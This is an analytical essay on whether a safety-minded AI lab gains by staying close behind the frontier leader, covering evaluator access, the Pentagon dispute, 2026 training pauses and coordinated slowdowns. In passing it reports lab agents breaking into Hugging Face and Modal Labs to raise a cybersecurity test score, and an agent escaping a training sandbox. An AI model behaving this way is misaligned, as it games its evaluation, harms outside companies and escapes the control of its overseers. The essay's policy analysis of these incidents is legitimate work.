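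Other pressures were pushing him the same way. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down. The next day US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the attack and called for "mandatory independent auditing", which one of his bills would require. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks, so they may have shared the idea privately.

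Anthropic's example therefore probably determined the form and the day of OpenAI's promise, but the Hugging Face attack would have forced OpenAI to promise something even without it.

The promise then shrank. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with an agreed scope:

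- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own controls.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.
- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and reward, and will probably test its monitoring systems again.
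- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics thought this fell far short. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one safety researcher said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and it expects to deepen the arrangements. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired that autumn, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise".

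Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and left out Altman's pledge. The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with the US government. If OpenAI now measures itself against the Accord, it has replaced Anthropic as the company's standard. That may be an improvement, since every signatory faces the same standard. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors.

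Anthropic's arrangement also has limits, and the race explains some of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab with close rivals has more reason to hide this kind of information. So staying close to its rivals gives a lab influence but can also make it less open, and public analysis of risk was one of the ways Anthropic was supposed to exert that influence.

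Even so, NPR found that the report raised concern about how close the top companies are to using AI to build its own successors, and prompted calls for new regulation.

Some apparent copying has a different cause. In June 2026 OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos two months earlier. But The Information reported that Altman told his staff the federal government had asked for the limited release, and that officials would approve access "customer by customer". It would therefore be a mistake to count this case as evidence for the race to the top.

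### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI. It wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work, and in March the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

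Holding its position hurt Anthropic, so its refusal is a better test of its convictions than any published policy. But its rivals did not join it. Desmarais reports that OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. Google signed one later, angering some of its employees, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

Here the two arguments for a close follower conflict. If Anthropic had been the only lab with a capable model, its refusal might have kept such models out of the uses it objected to. Because a rival was equally capable, the government could switch to it within days. The competition that stops a lab from abusing its power also weakens its power to refuse. People who trust elected governments more than companies will count this as a success for competition, since a private company could not veto military policy.

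Market-like forces gave Anthropic some support. Some users boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude, and by April investors valued Anthropic at $800 billion, level with OpenAI. This commercial success helped Anthropic hold its position, since a lab that depended on one large customer could not have absorbed the loss so easily. But in November the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that a federal appeals court's ruling upholding the designation still stood.

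The dispute also did not keep Anthropic out of rule-making for long. Seven months later, it was among the companies that signed the White House Accord.

### Whether commercial pressure changes the voice

Critics doubt the fourth premise, that a lab keeps its convictions while it competes, and their main example is OpenAI. In 2018 it gave nearly the same reason for staying at the cutting edge as Anthropic gave five years later. OpenAI has since dropped the stop-and-assist clause from its stated principles. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured into a for-profit business.

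A change in OpenAI's stated principles is weak evidence about its conduct. The company has since scrapped a model release over safety concerns, which it would be unlikely to do if it had stopped caring about safety. A lab that never revised its views would also be a poor guide, and Altman gives a reason for this revision. He thinks OpenAI's early worry about releasing GPT-2 was misplaced, and that the company learned from it to release models step by step.

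Outsiders have trouble telling whether a lab changed its position because it learned something or because it faced competitive pressure, since the changes so far have mostly made it easier to compete. A lab that was only learning should sometimes find that it had been too relaxed. Anthropic became more cautious between 2023, when it thought a pause pointless, and 2026, when it called for slower progress, though it wants rivals to slow down too. But its February decision to drop the pause pledge loosened its commitments.

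Critics also point out that people who distrusted a leading lab have responded by founding another at the frontier. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI promising to put safety first. If Anthropic disappoints its own staff, the same reasoning would support founding yet another lab, and the field would grow more crowded each time a lab founded this way lost people's trust. Defenders can answer that each new lab still improved on the one before, but that claim needs evidence of how the labs have behaved, and a new lab has had the least time to show that it keeps its promises.

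Staying close to the leader makes the pressure worse. A lab one month behind needs computing power on the leader's scale, and therefore investors who expect large returns, while a lab a year behind can manage with much less computing power.

### How close is close enough

A follower one month behind the leader would provide different benefits from one a year behind. The table covers cases where no other lab is closer to the leader.

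| Effect | One month behind | One year behind |
|---|---|---|
| Price the leader can charge, in the earlier example | 23 | 56 |
| Customers' choice if the leader mistreats them | A near-equal product | A product that may fail at the newest tasks |
| Safety research on the leader's newest kind of model | Almost at once | About a year late |
| General safety methods | Yes | Mostly yes |
| Practices that rivals copy | Yes | Probably, with less force |
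| A hearing when officials make rules | Yes | Usually |
| Lead left to the leader | 1 month | 12 months |

Only some of the benefits require a lab to stay close behind the leader. Low prices and an alternative to the leader's best product do, although a more distant rival would provide part of both. Research meant to catch dangers in the newest models does too. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. A lab a year behind would be studying older agents than the ones that could do this.

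Influence on AI rules seems to depend mostly on competence. Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, when his company's models trailed GPT-4. The other witnesses were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, academics who didn't run AI companies. Apollo Research's chief executive has also spoken in the Senate. The companies that agreed to hire auditors include Meta, which was still trying to rejoin the leading group, and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. Officials appear to want people who understand the technology and companies whose cooperation they need.

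Copying by other labs falls in between. The spread of safety policies in 2023 and 2024 suggests that a lab six months behind was close enough to be copied. Altman replied the same day when the two companies were level, and he probably would not have answered a lab a year behind so quickly. But he might have adopted the idea anyway after the Hugging Face attack. One clear case at each distance is too few to tell how fast influence fades as a lab falls further behind.

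A safety-minded lab that cares mainly about research methods, example and policy could therefore stay six months to a year behind and still achieve most of what it wants, while leaving the leader more room to slow down. But customers may not pay enough for the weaker model to fund the research, especially if they can get an open-weight model three months behind the leader for the price of running it. The same lag in months also becomes a larger gap in ability as progress speeds up. If the frontier moves twice as fast, a six-month lag leaves a lab as far behind in ability as a one-year lag used to. A lab that had settled on a safe distance in 2025 would have had to move closer in 2026 just to keep studying the same problems.

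## Whether leading labs use a lead to slow down, and whether close rivals can slow together

A follower that stays six months behind leaves the leader room to slow down, but this helps only if the leader does slow down. Until 2026 there was almost no public evidence on whether it would. That year both leading labs delayed work for safety reasons, and some of the delays affected model development as well as release.

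| Lab | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, announced in April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | No end date given | The model's hacking skills |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | An attack by its own agents, and signs of dangerous hacking skills in Astra |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

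### A release held back in April

Anthropic seems to have been about two months ahead of OpenAI when it announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed in June, and Fortune (2026) reports that US officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's newest models. One of those Anthropic models was roughly equal to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic used its lead to withhold a dangerous model from the public, which partly supports the premise that a leader would use some of its lead for safety. But the restriction applied to customers, and Anthropic's researchers could keep working on the next model. Withholding a model also protects a lead against distillation, so a company that cared only about staying ahead might have done the same if it could afford the lost revenue.

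Later release delays are harder to interpret because the government caused some of them. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers.

### OpenAI's pause in training

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the attack forced OpenAI to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking skills. It said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework requires (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*,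 2026).

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and many Astra experiments were waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring now added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

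This is better evidence than the Mythos case, because OpenAI slowed model development and followed a written rule while a strong rival was close. But the slowdown was short, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. OpenAI also had its own reason to slow down, since it had just publicly lost control of its agents. And it was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A lab in that position gives up less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

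Later in September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning trains it to write code or act as an assistant. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay.

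Anthropic's released models were level with OpenAI's that month, so it delayed without a visible lead. If a lab could slow down only while it was ahead, this should not have happened. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had slowed too. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time that autumn, which would have left the gap between them almost unchanged.

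Another reader asked whether the delay was real, since a lab that has just finished pretraining one generation of models would naturally shift its computing power to later stages of training and could call that a pause. Someone replied that Amodei had committed himself so publicly that an employee would expose a fake delay.

A third possibility is that six weeks without pretraining costs a lab very little.

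### Why the delay may amount to two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explained that the group got this figure from its modelling, assuming that research continues during the delay. He thinks the figure is slightly too low.

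A 42-day delay sets Anthropic back only two or three days because its staff can keep experimenting in the meantime, with help from the Claude models they already have. In January they can start with better methods than they had in November, so the delayed model should be better than the one they would have trained on time. The main loss is that the new model starts helping with research later. The lab still makes about 94% of the progress it would have made in those 42 days.

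Rivals' progress probably makes the effect on the whole field smaller still, because the world first faces a dangerous capability when the fastest lab builds it. Suppose two labs are equally likely to be first, and one of them loses three days. The delay matters only in the half of cases where that lab would have been first, so the expected date moves back by about a day and a half. With three equally likely labs, it moves back by a day. If one lab were far ahead, a three-day delay there would move the date back by the full three days.

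A close follower can therefore make a leader's pause less useful to the world without shortening it. This calculation assumes that rivals don't react. In Gan's model, they partly slow down when one lab holds back, which would make the pause somewhat more useful.

The estimate covers only when dangerous models arrive. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft regardless of how far the delay moves their arrival.

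### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve future models. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Lifland estimated how much such a wait would delay two milestones if labs kept to it as AI took over AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

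| Wait after each new model | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 months later | 126 days later |
| 90 days | About 2 months later | About 5 months later | No estimate |

The rule applies to every new model, so it delays later milestones by more than one waiting period. The delay is less than the sum of the waits because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that superhuman AI might be six generations of Claude away. Six waits would total 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. He compared Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while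 driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

Even so, a 14-day wait could put a lab that adopts it alone at a disadvantage. Four weeks is a small delay for the world, but it would be enough to put one of two evenly matched labs clearly behind.

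### What the delays show about a follower

The delays of 2026 are evidence against the strongest form of the critics' argument, that a leader with a close rival has no room to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed model development while the other was close. Both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. They may therefore have wanted longer delays, although a company that wants credit for restraint has a reason to emphasize what it gave up.

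Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a long lead at any point in the year, so nobody can say how long they would have waited without a close rival. Anthropic's written promise to delay while it has a "significant lead" is untested for the same reason. The pauses also had causes mostly unrelated to rivals, such as security failures at OpenAI. If OpenAI had been a year ahead when its agents attacked Hugging Face, it might have paused for two weeks or for six months.

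### The call to pace the frontier

Some researchers think closely matched labs might find it easier to slow down together than a leader and a distant follower would.

The companies began to discuss this openly in June 2026. OpenAI argued in a report that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. A day later Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or briefly pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, employees of the frontier labs published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people signed. They wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the tools for pacing the whole frontier did not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

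They describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. People inside the labs disagreed about how far the dilemma excused the labs' conduct. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with him about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival labs.

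Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

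These endorsements required little sacrifice. Musk and Hassabis run labs that were not among the two leaders by late November, and a trailing lab gains if the leaders slow down. Altman's endorsement is more significant because OpenAI was level with Anthropic and had already paused some training.

Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September. They promised safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that the Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before. The audits could still lower the risk by making labs put more effort into safety.

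By early December the labs had still not agreed on any limit to their pace. Three months is too short to call that a failure, especially since some kinds of agreement would need the government's help. It is also too short to show that the September endorsements changed anyone's plans.

### Why level labs might agree more easily

An agreement between unequal labs has to favour one of them. Stopping at a fixed level of capability lets the follower catch up, while freezing every lab where it is preserves the leader's lead. Labs with equal capabilities avoid this dispute because both rules have the same result for them.

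Gan's payoff formula, with its illustrative values, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose each of two labs has a business worth 1 and they compete for a prize worth 3. A lab that is a year ahead has a 71% chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is 1 + 0.71 × 3 = 3.13 if there is no catastrophe. An agreement that let the follower catch up would reduce this to 2.5. The leader would gain from signing only if the agreement raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about a quarter, say from 60% to 75%. With a three-month lead, a rise from 60% to 64% would be enough. Two labs that were already level would gain from any rise.

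A freeze reverses the problem, because a follower that is a year behind but expected to catch up would see its prospects fall from 2.5 to 1.87. It would sign only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe rose from 60% to about 80%.

Labs with similarly capable models also tend to face the same dangers at the same time. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if it had caused the attack itself. Managers at a lab whose models are a year older have less reason to be alarmed.

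The events of 2026 don't show that closeness was the cause. Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so they were probably close in earlier years too, yet they made no such call then. In 2026, however, AI began to speed up its own development and agents started attacking real companies. This fits the game theory of pacing, in which two firms can sustain a slowdown only once racing is dangerous enough.

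### Why level labs might find it harder

If two labs are level and the next is a year behind, the two can make a useful agreement to slow down without the others. If six labs are within a month of one another, all six have to join, because any lab left out would soon be in front. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two labs and 53% with six.

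Cheating also does more damage when the labs are close. A leader six months ahead can pause, discover that a rival secretly carried on for a month, and still be five months ahead. If the two had been level, the cheater would be a month ahead. Labs in a close race therefore have more reason to suspect each other and to cheat before the other does.

The labs outside the agreement limit how long it can last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so American labs would need an international deal. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Even if being close rivals helps OpenAI and Anthropic agree,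 it doesn't help bring in a Chinese lab that would have to accept second place.

### The obstacle in competition law

Companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking the law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of deals between rivals to sell less or to sell later. Good intentions are not a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional body's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

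This problem is worse when labs are close in capability. A lab with a long lead can legally slow down by itself. Two evenly matched labs need some form of understanding to slow down together, and their customers would have no better supplier to turn to.

The GovAI paper *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a way for rival developers to pause together. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related research and notifies the others, who pause too. Nobody resumes until safeguards are in place. In the mildest version, each company acts voluntarily under public pressure, which is easiest to defend in court but also easiest to abandon.

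Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that labs individually adopt "common limits" and promise not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This also avoids a formal deal. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute, although a regulator might suspect one if rivals announced identical limits in the same week.

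Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law binding every lab would remove that difficulty. Amodei now proposes one that would let the government block dangerous models and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI.

### Checking what happens inside a lab

A speed limit also needs something that outsiders can measure. Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and published OpenAI's figures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that labs rarely share such data and that he was eager to work on shared measures. He thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because a lab could use reinforcement learning to make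 its models much better at science or programming without changing the loss.

Altman and Brockman backed the measure on 30 November but didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

Anthropic's 14-day wait would be even harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to know which models advance the frontier, when training ended, and which of a model's internal uses count as improving its successors. Amodei describes a broad spectrum of such uses, from writing code that filters data to building the next model without human help. Lifland's group prefers a cap on the computing power that labs spend on AI research, which inspectors could at least measure.

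Amodei says embedded evaluators are the key to verifying any promise about pace. Only someone inside Anthropic could tell whether its six-week delay was a real pause or the usual gap between training runs. When labs are evenly matched, evaluators also have to notice a broken pause quickly, because even a month of secret work would put the lab that broke it ahead.
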